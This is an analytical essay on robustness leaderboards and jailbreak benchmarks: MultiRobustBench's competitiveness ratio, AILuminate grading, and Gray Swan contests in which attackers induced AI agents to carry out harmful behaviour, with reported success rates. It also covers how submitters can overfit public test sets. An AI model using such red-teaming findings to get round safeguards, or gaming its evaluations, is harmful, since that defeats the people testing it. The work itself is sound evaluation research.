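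MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, with a public leaderboard of named models, in the first quarter of 2026 and to update it regularly after that. In June 2026 its website still described the benchmark as a version 0.5 draft with anonymous results. The MLCommons benchmark for ordinary harmful prompts is further along and has, for each language, 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A model that did much better on the public prompts than on the private ones would probably have been tuned to the public set.

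### The image contest that stopped at the warm-up

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed an open contest for image classifiers. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get the model and its code, and could submit any picture that every human judge agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. The defense would fail if the model confidently mislabeled even one of these pictures.

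The rules dealt with several problems that fixed sets have:

- To stop models from abstaining on everything, a defense had to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly.
- The organisers would publish the attack images every week, and each new defense had to withstand all the earlier ones.
- Half of the prize money would go to the first defense to stay unbroken for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on breaking it.

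A team could train on every published image, so passing the old attacks would prove little. The real test was surviving 90 days of new attacks. The result was only "broken" or "unbroken", so dates matter a lot. The number of attackers matters too, since surviving 90 days against five would be less of an achievement than surviving 90 days against 500.

Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, which used ℓ∞, ℓ2 and spatial changes respectively. They expected many entries to do well on these attacks without resisting others. To demonstrate this, they wrote a defense in a few lines of code that added random noise to the image and hid the model's exact scores. It completely stopped the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, though RobustBench's eligibility rules would exclude it.

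The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists these results:

| Model | Submitted | Spatial | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Undefended network | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

Each model could leave out a fifth of the images, so the percentages cover the other 80%.

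The organisers wrote that they were checking the top entry and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a directory entry for the project, dates that note to April 2020. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a later listing, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. There is no sign that the full contest opened or that the organisers announced its cancellation. The perfect scores in the table therefore come from a fixed public set, the kind of result the organisers had warned about.

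*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest that also allowed large, visible changes to images. But the contest was meant to find stronger attacks, so it didn't provide the lasting test of defenses that Brown and colleagues had planned.

### Live attackers: the Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public red-teaming contests, in which people attack language models for prizes. A month-long contest in spring 2025, run with the UK AI Security Institute, tested AI agents, models that can use tools and act for a user. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, which the organisers released in four waves. The models stayed anonymous during the contest, whereas Brown and colleagues had planned to give their attackers open models.

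The participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 1.5% to 6.7% depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

The organisers then built a benchmark from the successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the benchmark's attacks had success rates near 100% against all the tested agents. The 3.4% figure is lower because it counts every attempt in the contest, including the failures, whereas the benchmark drew on attacks that had already worked. A reader who saw only one figure could badly misjudge how robust the agents were.

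Attacks collected this way are less effective against models they weren't written for. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) says that 15% to 50% of the attacks also work on other models. A new model tested only on stored attacks may therefore look safer than it would against people who can adapt their attacks to it.

NIST, the US standards agency, helped analyse another Gray Swan contest, with 13 models and more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people. Participants broke every model at least once. Under the rule that Brown and colleagues proposed, all 13 would have failed, leaving no ranking. Models that all have weaknesses can still be ranked by the share of attempts that succeed.

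Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024, about one every six weeks, and tested 147 models in them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the results. In the November 2026 contest, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the lowest and highest rates among the 24 models. The company had relaunched the contests a month earlier with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

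These rates aren't comparable with the ones from 2025, because the tasks, prizes and participants changed. Suppose experts make 1,000 attempts on a model and succeed 50 times, a rate of 5%. In the next contest, beginners add 9,000 attempts and succeed ten times. The overall rate is now 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6%, so the model looks about eight times as robust even though it hasn't changed. This could easily happen, because Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* rules set aside $5,000 for people who had never broken a model before.

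Including a few unchanged models in every contest would make results easier to compare across contests. If the success rate against an old model doubled between two contests, the organisers would know that the attackers had improved or the tasks had become easier. They could then judge new models relative to the old one.

Gray Swan also combines live contests, which it uses to collect attacks, with 17 benchmarks whose items it keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. Its staff test new models instead of waiting for submissions. On the benchmark for chemical-weapons safeguards, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. These figures are easier to compare than results from separate contests, if both models faced the same version of the benchmark.

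### Whether the competitiveness ratio would work for language models

Calculating CR requires a reference accuracy for each attack, which MultiRobustBench gets by training small networks on that attack alone. Jailbreak benchmarks have no equivalent. Training a separate language model for every jailbreak would be expensive, and jailbreaks don't have a natural size like ε that a tester could raise in twenty even steps.

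Even with unlimited computation, the reference would need a new definition for language models, because a model that refuses every request is safe under every attack. If that model counts as the best possible one, every reference accuracy is 100% and CR becomes the plain average safe rate. The classifier that labels every image a frog doesn't cause this problem on CIFAR-10, because it is right only 10% of the time.

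The score therefore has to reward useful answers too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index on which a model does well only if it refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Four of its five tests are public, and the company developed the fifth to check whether models keep refusing under common attacks. If a benchmark averaged the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, a model that refused everything would score 50%.

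AILuminate does use a reference, but in a different way. It compares a model's rate of harmful answers with that of one ordinary language model:

| Grade | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

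If the reference model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, a model with 12% gets "Good" and one with 35% gets "Poor". Grading against a reference model makes the scores easier to read, but it doesn't correct for the difficulty of each attack. Dividing every model's rate by the same number leaves the order unchanged, as with the rejected variant CR_exp.

The Resilience Gap compares each model with itself, so it can't replace CR either. A model that is already unsafe without an attack can have a small gap because its safe rate has less room to fall. The same thing happened with AILuminate's hazard categories, where prompts about sexual content had the smallest gap (6.4 points) but also the lowest safe rate under attack (52.87%).

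A closer substitute would be to use the best tested model as the reference for each attack. AILuminate already applies every attack to every model, so MLCommons has the data for this. In an invented example, the best safe rates so far are 90% under attack 1 and 40% under attack 2:

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average safe rate | Average ratio | Average ratio if the best rate under attack 2 rises to 80% |
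|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 20% | 54.0% | 73.9 | 61.4 |
| B | 72% | 32% | 52.0% | 80.0 | 60.0 |

Model B leads on the average ratio until someone enters a new model that is safe 80% of the time under attack 2, which puts model A ahead. Any strong new entry could reorder the others like this, whereas on MultiRobustBench only retraining the reference networks could. So the maintainers would have to freeze the references for each version of the benchmark. They would also have to exclude models that refuse too many harmless requests, since one such model could push every reference close to 100%.

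The attacker's spending is the most promising scale for attack strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it would cost to break four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while the testers found no method that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. A benchmark could report the safe rate at several budgets, much as MultiRobustBench reports accuracy at several values of ε. However, a budget is a less stable measure of strength than an ℓ2 distance, because the cost of an attack can drop sharply once someone publishes a better method.

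Models could also be compared by the number of attempts needed to break them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 231 attempts for a 50% chance of breaking the strongest model in Gray Swan's November contest, and six for the weakest. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true numbers could be quite different.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Benchmarks could use these grades to give more weight to dangerous attacks. The grades wouldn't supply the missing reference accuracies, because a dangerous attack can still be easy to defend against.

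A version of CR for language models is therefore possible, but only with frozen references, fixed budgets and a separate check for excessive refusals. Until a benchmark has all three, the safe rate under each attack, shown with the share of harmless requests the model answers, is easier to interpret than CR.

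## Do these leaderboards reward general defenses?

A general defense keeps much of its robustness under attacks that neither its designers nor the leaderboard anticipated. The argument that multi-attack leaderboards promote such defenses has four premises:

1. Researchers work to raise their rank.
2. A defense rises in the ranking mainly by resisting more kinds of attack.
3. The attacks in the test represent those that attackers may use later.
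4. Submitters don't fit their defenses to the attacks in the test.

If all four are true, competition for rank should lead to more general defenses. There is little sign of competition on MultiRobustBench, and robustness to its nine attack types is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that nobody has invented yet. Submitters don't seem to have fitted their defenses to the test so far, but no rule forbids it.

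### Whether researchers compete for rank

RobustBench's four main leaderboards list 186 defended models, which shows that researchers will enter a robustness leaderboard in large numbers. But Bunzel found no entries from after 2024, so interest may have faded even there.

MultiRobustBench started with 16 models that its creators chose, so these entries aren't evidence that anyone wanted to compete. At least one more, E-AT, has joined since; Wang and colleagues quote an official average competitiveness ratio (CR) of 52.17 for it. E-AT fine-tunes a model on several attacks and trains more often on the ones the model resists worst. Croce and Hein published it in 2022, before the leaderboard existed, so they can't have designed it to climb the ranking.

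Another sign of competition would be papers that report CR as their main result, but recent papers on multiple attacks mostly use other scores. For example, *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method based on statistics of a network's weights, reports accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and the union accuracy over all three.

| Paper | Year | How it summarises robustness to several attacks |
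|---|---|---|
| *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* | 2025 | Average and union accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Weighted average accuracy, with average CR in an appendix |
| *S2O* | 2026 | Accuracy under each norm, and union accuracy |
| Talluri | 2026 | Average and worst norm, plus a different score also called CR |
| Scionis and colleagues | 2026 | Defense Optimality Index |

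Dai helped create both MultiRobustBench and the first method in the table, yet the method's paper uses average and union accuracy. The Defense Optimality Index ranks defenses by how far they fall short of a "defense frontier". It covers four norms and doesn't require choosing one attack strength, but it includes no spatial or colour attacks.

Five papers are too few to estimate how often researchers use CR, but they suggest some reasons for avoiding it. Union accuracy over three norms needs three attacks and no reference networks, while the leaderboard's test covers 180 attacks on one small dataset. However, union accuracy gives researchers less reason to build general defenses, because all three attacks in *S2O* are familiar kinds of pixel noise.

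A leaderboard can also influence research without attracting entries. Talluri cites MultiRobustBench for its finding that every tested model did worse than random guessing in the worst case, and puts worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first in a list of five research gaps. Researchers who work on that problem may produce more general defenses even if they never submit one. The published finding would then matter much more than the live ranking in motivating them.

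### Whether rank rises with breadth

MultiRobustBench's average covers nine attack types, so a defense that resists only one of them can't score well. The weights still make some improvements much more valuable than others. In 2023, the gap between first and second place was 2.3 points of average CR. The second-placed team could have closed it in either of these ways:

- By raising its CR on elastic attacks alone by 21 points, since each type counts for 11% of the average.
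- By raising its CR on the three ℓp and two JPEG attacks by 4.2 points each, since these five types count for 55%.

Elastic attacks are among the hardest to resist, so the second option is probably much easier. It would move the team up the leaderboard without fixing the model's biggest weaknesses.

The second-placed model was trained only on ℓ2 attacks. Its high rank is still justified if ℓ2 training and more data make it resist many attacks, because a defense is general if it resists many attacks, however it was trained.

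The ranking doesn't show whether a model's robustness came from a better method or from more data. Someone choosing a model to use may not care, but this is more of a problem for researchers choosing which method to develop further.

The worst-case ranking has a different problem. Its three leaders have the lowest clean accuracies of the original 16 models. The leaderboard publishes both rankings along with clean accuracy, so readers can see when a model with a high worst-case CR has low clean accuracy. Comparing the rankings is less useful for finding narrow defenses with a high average, because thirteen of the 16 models have a worst-case CR between 0 and 2.47. The website's chart of CR by attack type is a better way to find a model's weaknesses.

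### Whether the test attacks represent later ones

Carlini argues in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that a new defense counts as progress over earlier defenses only if it works against future attacks. A leaderboard with a fixed list of attacks can support a claim of progress only if results on those attacks help predict results on others.

There is sometimes a mathematical reason to expect a defense against some attacks to work against others. Dai and colleagues cite a proof by Croce and Hein that a model robust to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes is also robust to changes in the other ℓp norms, up to a size that depends on the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits. For attacks outside the ℓp family, Dai and colleagues say little is known about which other attacks a defense will resist.

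Statistics can't fill this gap with only nine types. Suppose someone had drawn the nine at random from all the attack types that will ever exist, and we want to estimate a model's average accuracy over that whole population. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one:

probability of an error larger than t ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of attack types and t is the error as a fraction. With n = 9, the inequality guarantees only that the average is within 45 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Getting within five points would take about 740 types. Testing each type at twenty strengths doesn't help much, because a model that is weak against one strength of an attack is usually weak against nearby strengths too.

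The guarantee covers the worst possible case, so the real error would probably be smaller. If a model's accuracy varied between types with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error with nine types would be about 7 points. But Dai and colleagues took the nine types from published work on changes that are hard to see, rather than drawing them at random, and real attackers will use whatever works.

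How much this matters depends on the use. Dai and colleagues list several applications where attackers have a choice of methods:

- Someone who wants to remove a watermark from an image can use small pixel, spatial or colour changes. These are close to what MultiRobustBench tests.
- Someone who wants to fool face authentication can change the lighting. The leaderboard's colour attack covers this partly, but its brightness and contrast attacks don't count towards the ranking.
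- Someone who wants to avoid automated surveillance can wear clothes with a special design. None of the nine types is much like this.

A model's rank is therefore better evidence of robustness to the watermark than to the clothes. The correlations Li and colleagues measured support this. Accuracy under one ℓp attack predicted accuracy under other ℓp attacks well, but it barely predicted accuracy under some spatial and perceptual attacks.

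The leaderboard's existing data could be used to test whether its ranking carries over to new attacks. For each of the nine attack types, one could rank the models by their average CR on the other eight and see how well that ranking predicts their CR on the type left out. Good predictions for every type would make it more plausible that the ranking carries over to a tenth, while poor predictions for elastic or ReColor attacks would show that it doesn't carry over even within the list. The 2023 paper doesn't include this check. The result would be useful but rough, because there are 16 models and several share a training method.

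### Whether submitters fit defenses to the test

Teams can train on all nine attack types. MultiRobustBench reports the percentage of attacks that each model has seen, but doesn't use it to rank models. The percentage can also be low for a model that has seen every type. If a team trained on all nine types at the fourth of the twenty strengths, the leaderboard would count 36 attacks plus the no-attack condition, or 37 out of 181, and list the model as having seen only 20% of the attacks.

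One reply is that such training costs too much. In 2024, Dai and colleagues wrote that the best methods generated every attack for every training image, and that cheaper methods usually lost some robustness and remained untested outside the ℓp family. Wang and colleagues have since tested cheaper methods on a much wider set of 21 attacks, made up of the three usual ℓp attacks, a perceptual attack and 17 others such as elastic, JPEG, snow and fog. They started with models that already had ℓp training and fine-tuned them for ten passes through the data. The times in this table are averages over three datasets, and the accuracies are for CIFAR-10:

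| Attacks generated at each training step | Time | Weighted average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 33.5% |
| All 21, averaged | 13.1 hours | 51.5% |
| One, chosen at random | 40 minutes | 51.4% |
| One, chosen by their own method (CAS) | 40 minutes | 51.8% |

Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) tracks how much training on each attack has recently helped or harmed robustness to the others, and picks the helpful ones more often. Its advantage over random choice is about the size of the variation between runs. More importantly, training on one attack at a time was about twenty times faster than training on all 21 at once, and almost as effective. Training time is therefore no longer a strong reason to expect teams not to train on the test attacks.

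The other reply is that training on more of the test attacks hasn't produced a winner. Wang and colleagues also ran CAS models through the MultiRobustBench test and compared them with scores from the official leaderboard:

| Architecture | Leaderboard model | Its average CR | Average CR with CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularization | 58.74 | 61.87 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | E-AT | 52.17 | 51.89 |
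| WRN-28-10 | Madaan and colleagues, no extra data | 63.54 | 61.05 |
| ResNet-50 | Perceptual training | 58.49 | 57.17 |

CAS was trained on ℓp, elastic, JPEG and perceptual attacks, which covered most of the leaderboard's attack types in some form. On the larger WRN-28-10 network, it still scored 2.5 points below a model by Madaan and colleagues that was trained only on the three norms. But CAS used about a twelfth of the computation, and its training attacks didn't include StAdv or ReColor.

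These results are hard to interpret because ResNet-18 and PreAct ResNet-18 are almost the same network, yet their CAS scores differ by ten points, far more than CAS differs from the leaderboard model in any row. Something other than the list of attacks must matter a lot, perhaps the model the fine-tuning started from. Wang and colleagues don't give CRs for the starting models, so the table doesn't show how much the training helped.

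They also didn't try to fit the leaderboard. A team could do so by adding the two missing attacks and adjusting the training to the leaderboard's weights. When Wang and colleagues trained models on all 21 attacks, raising the weight of each ℓp attack from 1 to 12 increased average accuracy on ℓp attacks from 50.4% to 53.2% and reduced it on the others from 53.0% to 49.2%. A team can therefore shift robustness towards the attacks that count most in the leaderboard's score.

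Still, fitting a model to nine attack types isn't easy. In a separate test with three passes of fine-tuning per attack, training on JPEG attacks reduced robustness against other attacks the most. JPEG attacks make up 22% of the leaderboard's average. Training on Gabor noise, which doesn't count towards the ranking, helped against both ℓp and elastic attacks. When Dai and colleagues added elastic attacks to perceptual training, the results hardly changed.

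Teams can also choose settings that score well on the public attacks, and the percentage of attacks seen doesn't account for this. The original 16 models are less likely than later entries to have been tuned this way, because their designers chose the settings before the public leaderboard existed. But some of those designers had already tested on StAdv or ReColor.

### What general research on leaderboards adds

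Competitions in other areas of machine learning have had similar problems for years. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies contests in which teams submit predicted labels for the test inputs. The organisers keep the correct labels secret and return a score. A team that uses each score to improve its next submission can overfit to the test set.

Suppose a contest has 10,000 test items with yes-or-no labels, and a team submits 100 lists of random guesses. Each list scores close to 50%, some slightly higher by chance. The team reverses every list that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote for each item. The combined list will score about 53%. With 400 random lists it will score about 56%, although it would get only 50% on new items. Blum and Hardt found that the error of the usual system, which returns a score for every submission, grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

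Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one point, a team at 60% that submits a list scoring 60.6% still sees 60%, so small lucky gains give the team no information. With k submissions and n test items, the error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k.

Later papers found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that badly overfits it when the test set is small, because the system still reveals the exact rounded score of the best submission. The paper proposes returning an estimate from a random resample of the test data instead. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds the Ladder fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to many accounts. Blum and Hardt had anticipated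 this problem and suggested a version that keeps a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking, so it doesn't matter who owns an account.

The Ladder wouldn't help MultiRobustBench in its present form, because CIFAR-10's test labels and the attacks are public and a team can calculate its own score as often as it likes. The Ladder also protects only against fitting the test images. If organisers used new images with the same nine attack types, a model fitted to those types would still do well. The method would be useful for a leaderboard with hidden attacks, where scores are the main way information leaks out.

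Overfitting isn't inevitable either. Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The submissions had overfitted very little to the original leaderboard, and the Ladder ranked them in nearly the same order.

Selective submission applies more directly to these leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, and found that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. On MultiRobustBench, any team can test several versions of a defense and submit only the best one without the organisers' help.

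Choosing the best of 27 versions raises the score only modestly if they differ only by chance. For example, if average CR varied between training runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 27 runs would score about one point too high, which is less than the gap between first and second place in 2023. Choosing among 27 different designs could raise the score much more. Some of that gain would be a real improvement, but some would come from picking a design that happens to suit these nine attack types.

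*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) found that the more model rankings differed across a benchmark's tasks, the more easily trivial changes to the benchmark altered the overall ranking. Honest submitters can't avoid this problem.

If model A beats model B under every attack, A has the higher weighted average whatever the weights. If each model wins under some attacks, some weights put A first and others put B first. So the order on MultiRobustBench can depend on the weights and on the reference networks. A leaderboard with nine nearly identical attacks would have a very stable ranking, but that ranking would be weak evidence of how general the defenses are.

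### Changes that would strengthen the argument

Four changes would each address a particular weakness:

| Change | Premise it supports | What MultiRobustBench does now |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for seen and unseen attacks | Submitters don't fit the test | Shows a chart for each model but doesn't rank by it |
| New attacks for models that no longer change | Test attacks represent later ones, and submitters don't fit the test | Plans to add attacks |
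| A minimum clean accuracy | Rank rises with breadth | Lists clean accuracy |
| Hidden attacks | Submitters don't fit the test | Uses only public attacks |

**Separate scores.** The website can already draw a bar chart that compares "CR-in" with "CR-out", presumably for attacks inside and outside a model's training. Ranking models by the second figure would remove the reward for training on the test attacks. But models with different training have different unseen attacks, so their scores wouldn't be directly comparable. In this invented example, model A trained on noise and model B on spatial attacks:

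| Model | CR on noise | CR on spatial | CR on colour | Average on its unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 (seen) | 30 | 60 | 45.0 |
| B | 50 | 70 (seen) | 45 | 47.5 |

Model B has the higher average on unseen attacks, partly because its average excludes spatial attacks, which it has seen. On colour, the only type that neither model has seen, A is 15 points ahead. Comparing each pair of models only on the types that neither trained on would be fairer, but this wouldn't work for a model trained on all nine types.

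The maintainers could record when each team submitted its model, then test the unchanged model on attacks published after that date. The team couldn't have trained the model on those attacks or tuned its settings to them. Unlike the other changes, this would directly test whether a high rank predicts robustness to later attacks.

A first test of MultiRobustBench's ranking is already possible, using attacks released after the designers of its 16 original models had finished. Kaufmann and colleagues added wood, glitch and kaleidoscope attacks to ImageNet-UA in August 2023, and that benchmark has a CIFAR-10 version. If the models that led in 2023 also do best on these attacks, the ranking is more useful than one would expect from its nine attack types alone. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because the new attacks are visible and MultiRobustBench's are meant to be imperceptible.

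This approach takes continuing work because, under the current method, each new attack type needs 60 reference networks, and testing 16 models on it could take up to 800,000 single-image attacks. Older models would also face more new attacks than recent ones, so a fair comparison would use only attacks newer than every model being compared. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat one defense, need separate treatment. Carlini warns against comparing one defense's score on fixed attacks with another's on adaptive attacks, because the adaptive test is harder.

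A minimum clean accuracy of 80% would remove the top three models in the 2023 worst-case ranking, which score about 72%, but keep the top three in the average ranking. It would also exclude a classifier that always gives the same answer. Bunzel lists the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 as 93.02%, so the manifold-regularized model, which uses the same architecture, loses about 21 points.

No single cutoff suits everyone. Bunzel says one company may accept a loss of two points as insurance against attacks, while a loss of ten could make a model unusable, and therefore keeps clean and robust accuracy separate. Letting visitors filter by their own minimum would follow the same principle. The filter wouldn't fix the worst-case ranking, because without its three leaders the best remaining score would be below 2.47.

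If the attacks were secret, the organisers could use the Ladder to limit what teams learn from repeated submissions. But researchers would lose the detailed results that help explain why a defense fails. The organisers could instead keep the nine public attack types for diagnosis and add a few hidden ones for the ranking. As with AILuminate, the hidden types would guard against tuning defenses to the test but wouldn't represent attacks that nobody has invented yet.

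None of these changes would give researchers a reason to take part, and most would increase the computation needed for testing. Testing on 1,000 images instead of 10,000 would take a tenth of the computation, but it would raise the standard error of a 50% accuracy from 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to find a model that fails badly on spatial attacks, but often not to tell which of the top two models is better.
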